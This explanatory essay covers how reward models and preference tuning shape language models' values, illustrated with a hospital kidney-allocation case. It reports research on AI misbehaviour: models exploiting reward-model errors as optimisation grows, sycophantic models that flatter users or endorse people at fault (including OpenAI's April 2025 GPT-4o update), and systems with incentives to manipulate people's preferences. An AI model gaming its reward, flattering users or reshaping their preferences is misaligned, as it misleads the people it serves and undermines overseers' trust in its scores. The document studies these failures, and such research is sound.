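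The wording of the question affected how sharply the models distinguished among answers, as well as their order. When the question asked for the "best thing ever", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the "worst thing ever", the pattern reversed on average, though in only five of the models individually. Similarly, people pay more attention to a holiday's attractions when choosing one, and to its drawbacks when deciding which to cancel. Developers normally ask people which answer is better, so reward models may be poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one. A hospital could check for this by asking who should get the kidney and, separately, who should be refused it.

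Christian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. The average correlation between a model's ranking and the users' was 0.29, meaning that they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The models agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

| Item | Users' rank | Models' average rank |
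|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The models put "Black people" near the bottom of a list of more than 7,000 items. The researchers suggest that terms for such groups appear disproportionately often in the offensive answers that people reject, and that the models learn to mark down the terms themselves. If so, an effort to make models less harmful has introduced a new harm. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context. A low score for a two-word answer also doesn't prove that a model would treat a Black patient worse, but it gives a hospital good reason to test for this by changing only the patient's race in the file.

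Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it is built on, not from anybody's choices. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The language models already differed in this way before anyone tuned them.

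The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early and then levelled off. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, so more data can correct some inherited biases. But a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of models that another team had trained by a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000. A hospital that tuned two models on the same assessors' choices could therefore get different recommendations about A and B because it had started from different models.

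Reward models also respond to superficial features of an answer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on a well-known set of comparisons from Anthropic. None scored above 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when they also gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the question, so the choices had contained more usable information than the original models extracted.

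Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that they were still biased with respect to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position. The researchers could remove some of the simpler biases after training, using few labelled examples and without making the scores worse overall, but they found others harder to remove this way.

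*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes another repair. It identifies six kinds of superficial cue that might raise a score, and rewrites rejected answers to include one without improving their substance. It then trains three reward models to keep preferring the original chosen answers. All three became less susceptible to such cues and largely kept their general ability. In the kidney case, developers could pad a weak recommendation with sympathetic phrases and train the model to keep preferring a better one. This works because everyone can agree in advance that the padding should not count. Developers could not build such training pairs for B's children without first deciding whether the children should count.

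Training a model on one value can change how well it follows others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four language models on 49 values, one at a time, with 4,000 comparisons for each. They then tested how far each trained model followed 66 values in situations where two values conflicted. Side effects on other values were common. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activations predicted them better, though far from perfectly (0.45). A hospital that tuned a model to show more compassion would therefore have to test whether it had also become less fair or less honest, because it could hardly predict this from the meanings of the words.

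## What happens when a model is trained to please

A hospital that tuned a model to be more compassionate would probably judge the model's progress by a reward model's scores. These scores only estimate what people would choose, and they become less reliable the more a developer trains a model to raise them.

### Why a high score can mislead

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's real quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. If a program writes hundreds of answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average.

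Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that more selection can make answers worse. Random mistakes of this kind would not have that effect, because they would only make improvements smaller than they look. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores.

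As the optimisation went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell. When a program picks the best of *n* answers, the true score follows the formula

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The drift is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

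| Answers to choose from | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

In the formula for reinforcement learning, β log *d* replaces β*d*. The true score probably falls because a model that has drifted far enough can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. Penalizing drift had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

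The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods, such as DPO, that train directly on the comparisons.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable improvement grows roughly with √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the improvement by only about 1.4. The formula also implies that developers should let the permitted drift grow only as fast as log *M*.

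In both experiments, the model that provided the labels also provided the scores that counted as the truth. But human judges may prefer a flattering answer to a better one. If they do, more comparisons would only train the reward model to reward flattery more reliably.

### Rewarding a model for a simulated user's feelings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, tried to train a model for empathy directly, by rewarding it according to how a simulated user felt. Their method works as follows:

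1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a given character, background, goal for the conversation and hidden intention.
2. The model in training replies to that person's message.
3. DeepSeek-V3 works out how the reply would make the person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message.
4. The conversation ends when it meets the person's emotional goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns.
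5. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and quarrels. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Successful conversations | 2% | 42% |
| Failed conversations | 76% | 9% |
| Mathematics test | 77.8 | 76.6 |
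| Programming test | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Test of following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 for emotion. The trained model praised people more and showed more understanding of their feelings, but still seldom gave advice. Training with a stricter, more reserved simulated user gave a worse result, 66.4.

Simulated users let developers run thousands of conversations without experimenting on people in distress. The results show that a small model can learn to raise this score over several turns without losing much general ability. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both the training and the test, so a model that had only learned DeepSeek-V3's quirks would have done well in both. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the score correlates with established measures of empathy. They call it "verifiable" because it comes with recorded reasoning, but nobody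 can check it against a real person's feelings the way they could check a sum. Even a perfect measure of how someone felt at the end of a conversation would not show whether the advice helped them.

The trained model sometimes fails even by the simulated user's standards. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which the trained model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict and the emotion score fell to 10. With the untrained model, the score ended at 45. This is a single example, chosen by researchers promoting a rival method.

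### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found a more general problem. Of the people RLVER simulates, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the model in training cannot identify them. The researchers repeated the training with different shares of such users, from none to half. They gave each trained model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

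The original model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. Training without any validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each increase of ten percentage points in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points.

The trained models could still distinguish between writers who were at fault and those who were not, but they had lowered their threshold for endorsing anyone, so they endorsed more writers in both groups. The original model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault and 61% of those who were not. Under the usual statistical assumptions, if its threshold were lowered until it endorsed 50% of the at-fault writers, it would also endorse about 75% of the others.

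Asking the model for honesty made little difference. Training with validation-seeking users raised endorsement by 13 points when at-fault writers made no request, and by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted. It then endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. The extra information changed which users it flattered but did not make its endorsements depend more closely on fault.

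Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users, or adding some who reward a model for challenging them. Engineers can easily change the mix, but someone has to decide how often a model should risk excusing a person who was wrong to avoid blaming someone who wasn't. These experiments used simulated users and mostly one small model, so the size of the effect may differ with real users or other models.

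### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to sound caring can also affect its answers to factual questions. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, making them warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They then asked each model questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

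The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |

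In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm model gave a sympathetic reply that agreed with it. The increases of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the abstract are well above most of these averages.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any further training would have done the same damage. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

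Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the root cause. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source and included a version with the original replies. Training on the original replies often harmed performance as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama's score in mathematics fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies, but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, general conversations used in training and tests made up of single questions.

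That mismatch may explain much of the damage in their own models, but not why the cold versions did so little harm in the earlier study. Warmth could still make a model more likely to agree with a sad user, even if general conversations make it worse at mathematics for another reason.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, written in a tone suited to each task, such as direct for mathematics, firm for resisting flattery and warm for emotional support. This generally did much less damage. Llama avoided sycophancy in 9.6% of its answers, up from 3.7%, but it still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time. Better training data can make a warm model more accurate, but changing a model's tone evidently does not eliminate its sycophancy.

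For the kidney assessor, the dangerous case would be a message such as "I'm heartbroken for these children, and I'm sure B has waited longest." If another patient had waited longer, a model that had learned to comfort people might not correct the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model had learned to flatter users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

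ChatGPT's users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The update added these ratings to the signals that determined the reward in training. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was the company's own early assessment, and it did not measure how much each change contributed.

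The update did well in the company's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

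OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change could help if people later regret following flattering advice, but it would help less if the advice also changed their view of what had happened.

### Advice that makes an apology less likely

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery has that effect. They first compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with people who had responded to similar requests. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

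The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

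People who received flattering replies to an imagined conflict were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot were 10% less willing to do so and rated themselves 25% more in the right. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

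These judgements did not depend significantly on whether a reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether people thought a human or a computer had written it. A hospital therefore could not prevent this effect just by giving its program a neutral tone.

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the adviser again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward the advice that makes people less willing to apologise.

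The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers measured what people said and wrote straight afterwards, not whether they later reconciled.

Flattery may have less influence on other kinds of decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that chatbots built to be more sycophantic than usual did not polarise people's choices.

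### Whether newer models flatter less

Developers have known about the problem and had ways to measure it since the GPT-4o episode, but progress has been uneven. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, which was not significantly different from the 2.0 score.

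*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Kimi K3, in conversations of several turns. The risk in 390 of the conversations was that the model would be sycophantic, and in the other 110 that it would withhold support the user deserved. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with only one question would miss most of them.

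An instruction to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made seven of them withhold deserved support significantly more often. About half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two models withhold deserved support significantly more often.

This resembles the lowered threshold in the RLVER experiments, except that the threshold moves the other way. A model that judged each case better could make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But as long as a model makes some mistakes, reducing one kind may increase the other, so its developer has to decide which is worse. For example, a hospital might accept some coldness in a program that checks an assessor's reasoning, but not in one that tells a patient they will not get a kidney.

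### When the system changes what people want

All these methods score a model by people's preferences, so a model can raise its score either by satisfying those preferences or by changing them. Suppose a hospital compares two programs by how often its assessors agree with their recommendations. The first adapts to the assessors' views. The second always favours the patient who would gain the most years of life, and gives a persuasive explanation of why those years matter. Over a year, the explanations persuade many assessors, who then agree with the second program's recommendations more often.

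| | Agreement by the assessors' original standards | Agreement by their standards a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Program that adapts | 80% | 80% |
| Program that persuades | 60% | 90% |

The first program is better by the original standards, and the second is better by the later ones. Even if the assessors answered every question consistently on both dates, the hospital could still be unsure which program to choose.

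*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single fixed reward function, which scores each action and its result. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, *R*_θ, where θ stands for what the person wants at the time. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action with the same result can receive different rewards under the person's earlier and later preferences. A system that aims for high rewards over time may then have an incentive to change the person's preferences.

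Always using the earlier preferences would stop a program from benefiting from manipulation, but it would also hold an assessor to a view they had abandoned for good reason. Always using the later ones would allow for learning but also reward a program for wearing people down until they agreed.

A hospital might instead allow only changes that the assessors would approve of both before and after. But people often cannot approve of a change in advance because they have not yet had the experience that would justify it. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

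A hospital could at least find out whether its program was changing people by randomly assigning some assessors to work without it, giving both groups the same test cases each year and checking whether their answers grew apart. If those who used the program came to care more about years gained than the others, the hospital would know that the program had influenced them. To decide whether they had learned something or only been worn down, the hospital would have to look at how the program had persuaded them and judge whether that was a fair way to change someone's mind.

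## How the preferences of people who disagree are combined

Assessors disagree about patients even when no program has influenced them. If a hospital tunes one model on all their choices, the model produces a single set of scores, so the training must have combined their conflicting views. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, helps identify the rule used to combine them.

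### A voting rule that nobody chose

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that standard preference tuning ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options. The count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it.

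Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Here the options are three rules for allocating kidneys. One gives priority to the patient who would gain the most years of life, one to the patient who has waited longest, and one to parents.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
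|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Years | Wait | Parents |
| 4 | Years | Parents | Wait |
| 9 | Wait | Parents | Years |
| 4 | Parents | Years | Wait |
| 2 | Parents | Wait | Years |

Borda's rule gives "parents" 25 points, "wait" 24 and "years" 20. Each of the 23 voters compares each option with two others, so "parents" wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, or 54%. A reward model trained on these voters' choices would score "parents" highest, although the fewest voters put it first.

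Other well-known rules give different results. An instant run-off eliminates "parents", which has the fewest first choices, and "years" then beats "wait" by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method compares the options two at a time. "Years" beats "wait" 12–11, "wait" beats "parents" 13–10, and "parents" beats "years" 15–8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The method drops the narrowest result, which leaves "wait" as the winner. The same ballots therefore produce three different winners, and collecting more ballots like these would not show which rule to use.

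Tuning follows Borda because, when the scores fit the data as well as possible, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and an option with a higher score always has more predicted wins. The exact result assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score. Small decisions about the data can change the rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers replace split votes with the majority's answer before training. This produces Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes an option wins. The three kidney rules would then tie, with one win each.

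Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who is answering. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. After tuning, the chatbot leaves the grants out, which slightly improves the advice for most students but badly harms those who need the money.

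### A mild majority and a strong minority

The Pell Grant example depends on how much each group cares. Suppose a hospital asks 100 people to choose between a larger car park (policy A) and a free bus to the dialysis clinic (policy B).

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty people who drive | 1 | 0 |
| Forty people who cannot drive | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

If everyone chooses the policy they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But B's average utility is 4, about 6.7 times A's average of 0.6, so the hospital could have achieved a higher average utility with B.

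In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a tuning method's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the best possible average utility.

They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with some randomness, which can help show how much people care. If the formula applies directly to the utilities above, the drivers choose A only 73% of the time, because they care little, while the others choose B almost every time. A then wins only 44% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score. A would get the higher score only if the drivers chose it more than five times in six. Slight preferences are therefore harder to distinguish from strong ones when people choose consistently.

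Let *k* measure this reliability when utilities run from 0 to 1. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*k*/2) × (1 + e^(−*k*)) / (1 − e^(−*k*))

which is close to *k*/2 when *k* is large. At *k* = 5, the limit is about 2.5. To see why, suppose 20% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. At *k* = 5, every comparison splits about evenly, so no method can identify the special answer, and if there are many answers, a guess will usually miss it. Yet its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others.

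| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About *k*/2 | About *k*/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about *k*, at most proportional to *k*² | Can grow exponentially with *k* |

These figures are for large *k*. Nash learning from human feedback uses the comparisons directly, without turning them into scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. For the 23 voters, that mix is "wait" 64% of the time, "years" 27% and "parents" 9%. Nash learning has the lowest distortion that single comparisons allow, but a hospital might not want to choose its allocation rule by lottery.

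RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far the tuned model can drift from the starting model. An answer's score may depend mostly on comparisons with a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The tuned model cannot give that answer often either, and the scores may rank the answers it can give in the wrong order. The distortion can be unlimited if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways. These are worst cases, so they do not show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

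### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A designer might hope to find a rule without such faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is a limit to what any rule based on rankings can do. Suppose that at least two people rank at least three options, and that a procedure turns their rankings into a group ranking. Arrow's conditions are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
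2. **A complete, consistent result.** It compares every pair of options, and if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z.
3. **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y.
5. **No dictator.** There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

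No procedure satisfies all five. Borda's rule breaks the fourth. It put "parents" above "wait" by 25 points to 24. But if the hospital withdraws "years" from the ballot, "wait" beats "parents" by 13 votes to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two options.

The theorem rules out any procedure that uses only rankings and always meets all five conditions. It doesn't imply that groups cannot make sensible decisions, or that all voting rules are equally bad. A committee of human assessors that combined its members' rankings would face the same limit, so the theorem is no reason to prefer human judges to computers.

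Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to weaken the fourth condition, because keeping it tends to give one person or a small group control or a veto. Other options on the ballot can then affect the result. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of "wait", such as "longest on dialysis", and every voter ranks it just below the original. Borda's rule now gives "wait" 47 points, "parents" 35 and "years" 32, so the copy changes the winner. This matters for language models because they can easily write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but designers still have to define "close".

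Another way out is to drop the first condition. If the options lie along a line, such as low to high spending, and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite, majority votes do not go round in a circle. The 23 voters do not fit this pattern, because each of the three kidney rules is somebody's last choice. If the rules lay along a line, nobody would rank the middle one last.

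The hospital could also measure how strongly people prefer each option. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that information of this kind, comparable between people, is the most promising escape. In the example of the car park and the bus, the hospital would then choose the bus. This method requires one person's unit of utility to represent the same benefit as another's. If the drivers' 1 stood for as large a benefit as the other group's 10, the car park would have the higher average. People's choices between the two policies cannot show whether their units match, and people may rate their preferences on different scales.

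People can also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a judge who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would bring it down to 4, closer to the 3 the judge wants. The median would remove this incentive because it is 6 either way, but it would also ignore how far the judge's view is from the others'.

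Rankings do not prevent dishonesty either. If two of the nine voters who prefer "wait" falsely rank "parents" last, "parents" falls to 23 points, "years" rises to 22 and "wait" wins with 24. Assessors would have the same incentive to misreport their preferences if they knew that a hospital was tuning a model on their choices.

### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the vote an explicit step in training. Several people would rank the same answers, and developers would combine the rankings using a voting rule chosen in advance, then train the reward model on the result. Developers could instead train a model to predict each person's ratings, use it to simulate a representative sample of the people affected, and combine the simulated ratings. Either way, critics could see which rule the developers had used and argue for another.

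A good voting rule may lose its advantages when a reward model has to generalise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. It proves that the standard way of fitting the weights can violate unanimity, so the model may score Y above X even though everyone prefers X. The model can also rank some pairs against the majority's preference, even when other weights would match the majority on every pair.

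Unanimity can fail because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the weights that best fit many contested pairs may reverse the order of a pair that everyone agrees on. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, based on Copeland's, that avoids both faults. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that reduces such violations on artificial and real data. An engineer can therefore repair this kind of failure once somebody has decided which conditions the result must meet.

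Siththaranjan and colleagues tried another approach, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They trained it on comparisons in which some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, without recording which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When the researchers used the new model and judged each answer by the low end of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range is also a sign of hidden disagreement. However, judging answers by the low end penalises any answer that a minority strongly dislikes.

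### How well models reflect a split

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether language models reproduce both the majority view and the spread of human opinion. They used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 51,776 verdicts from its members. They rewrote each post and kept only those that a model no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared the share of human verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable with the model's share.

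The best single models, from OpenAI, differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points, and a panel of different models differed by 22. The match was good where people nearly all agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 34 points for the single models and 30 for the panel, and even the best models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

Some of this decline is unavoidable for a model that answers consistently. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be 5 points off when 95% of people agreed and 45 points off when 55% did. The result therefore shows that a hospital could not learn how divided its assessors are by asking such a model the same question many times, but not that the models' verdicts on contested cases were wrong.

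The models' reasons also covered a narrower range of values. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of the values in their reasons, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the values in the models' reasons and 5.5% of those in people's. Russo and colleagues improved the match with human verdicts by 64% when they prompted the models with different sets of values, drawn from those people mention on each topic. The study used older models, and the forum's members are not a representative sample of any population.

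### Separate models, stated disagreement or public principles

One practical response to disagreement is to give users different answers according to the groups they belong to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for doing this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Developers can also tune for individuals. The system described in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) needs only a few weights on shared components for each new user, rather than a whole new reward model.

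This works well for coffee because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's. Halpern and colleagues warn that for other subjects, personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Personal models would not solve the kidney problem, because the hospital has only one kidney and one assessor's model might recommend patient A while another's recommends patient B.

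A model could instead report the disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule to select several answers that represent the range of opinion. The model would then list those answers. In the kidney case, it might report that most assessors would choose B because of the longer wait, but that a large minority would choose A for the extra years. This would help an assessor who has to decide, but it would not make the decision. Somebody would also have to choose which views to include. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the case for representing several views but argues that developers should first set non-negotiable standards. It acknowledges that these standards would exclude many preferences people actually have.

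The remaining option is to agree on principles in public. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements replace human choices in training. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's developers wrote their list in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a later project, Collective Constitutional AI, drew on public input. Patients could read a principle such as "a year of waiting counts as much as a year of life gained" and object to it before it affected anyone, which they could not do with the internal values of a reward model.

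Public principles suit a shared decision better than personal models do, but people still have to combine their views to write them. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody must also use discretion when the principles conflict, as "do the most good" and "treat patients fairly" do for A and B. The hospital would also have to decide who takes part. If it tunes a model only on its assessors' choices, patients have no vote. It could invite a representative group of patients and other citizens to set the weights, using a voting rule announced beforehand, and leave the assessors to establish the facts about each patient.

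## How models compare with human judges and jurors

If citizens have publicly agreed on the weights, an assessor who gives a patient extra credit out of pity departs from that agreement. Courts have faced a similar problem for much longer. American federal judges swear to do justice "without respect to persons", and most judges say that their feelings about the people before them do not affect their rulings. Lawyers call a judge formalist for deciding cases by the stated legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or whether the result is fair. Some language models have been more formalist than judges in experiments, but other experiments have found models that respond to a person's story.

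### What sympathy does to judges

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested about 1,800 judges in the United States and Canada. They handed out short hypothetical cases at training events. Each judge read one randomly chosen version of a case and answered anonymously. The versions described different people but raised the same legal question.

In the first case, a man from Peru had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. In one version he wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and in the other he had come to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. His purpose affected the rulings, although it is not part of the offence.

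| Case (judges taking part) | Ruling | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa (508) | It was forgery | Father of a sick child: 44% | Cartel's hired man: 60% |
| Medical marijuana (138) | Charge dismissed | Man dying of bone cancer: 84% | Young man with mild seizures and a record of violence: 54% |
| Strip search in jail (106 of 231) | City's policy unlawful | Student protester: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
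| Credit card debt (201) | Debt cancelled | Trip to care for a sick mother: 52% | Spring-break holiday: 32% |
| Drugs in a locker (366) | Evidence allowed | Marijuana: 44% | Heroin: 55% |
| Pollution (391) | Median punitive damages | Local defendant: $1 million | Defendant from another state: $1.5 million |

The result for the locker could be due to chance. It became statistically significant when the researchers left out a group of judges who had read about a smaller amount of heroin.

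These effects are large, but most judges would probably have ruled the same way in both versions. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, the father's story changed the ruling of about one judge in six. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges did this deliberately. They think sympathy made one side's arguments seem stronger, and that the judges then relied on those arguments.

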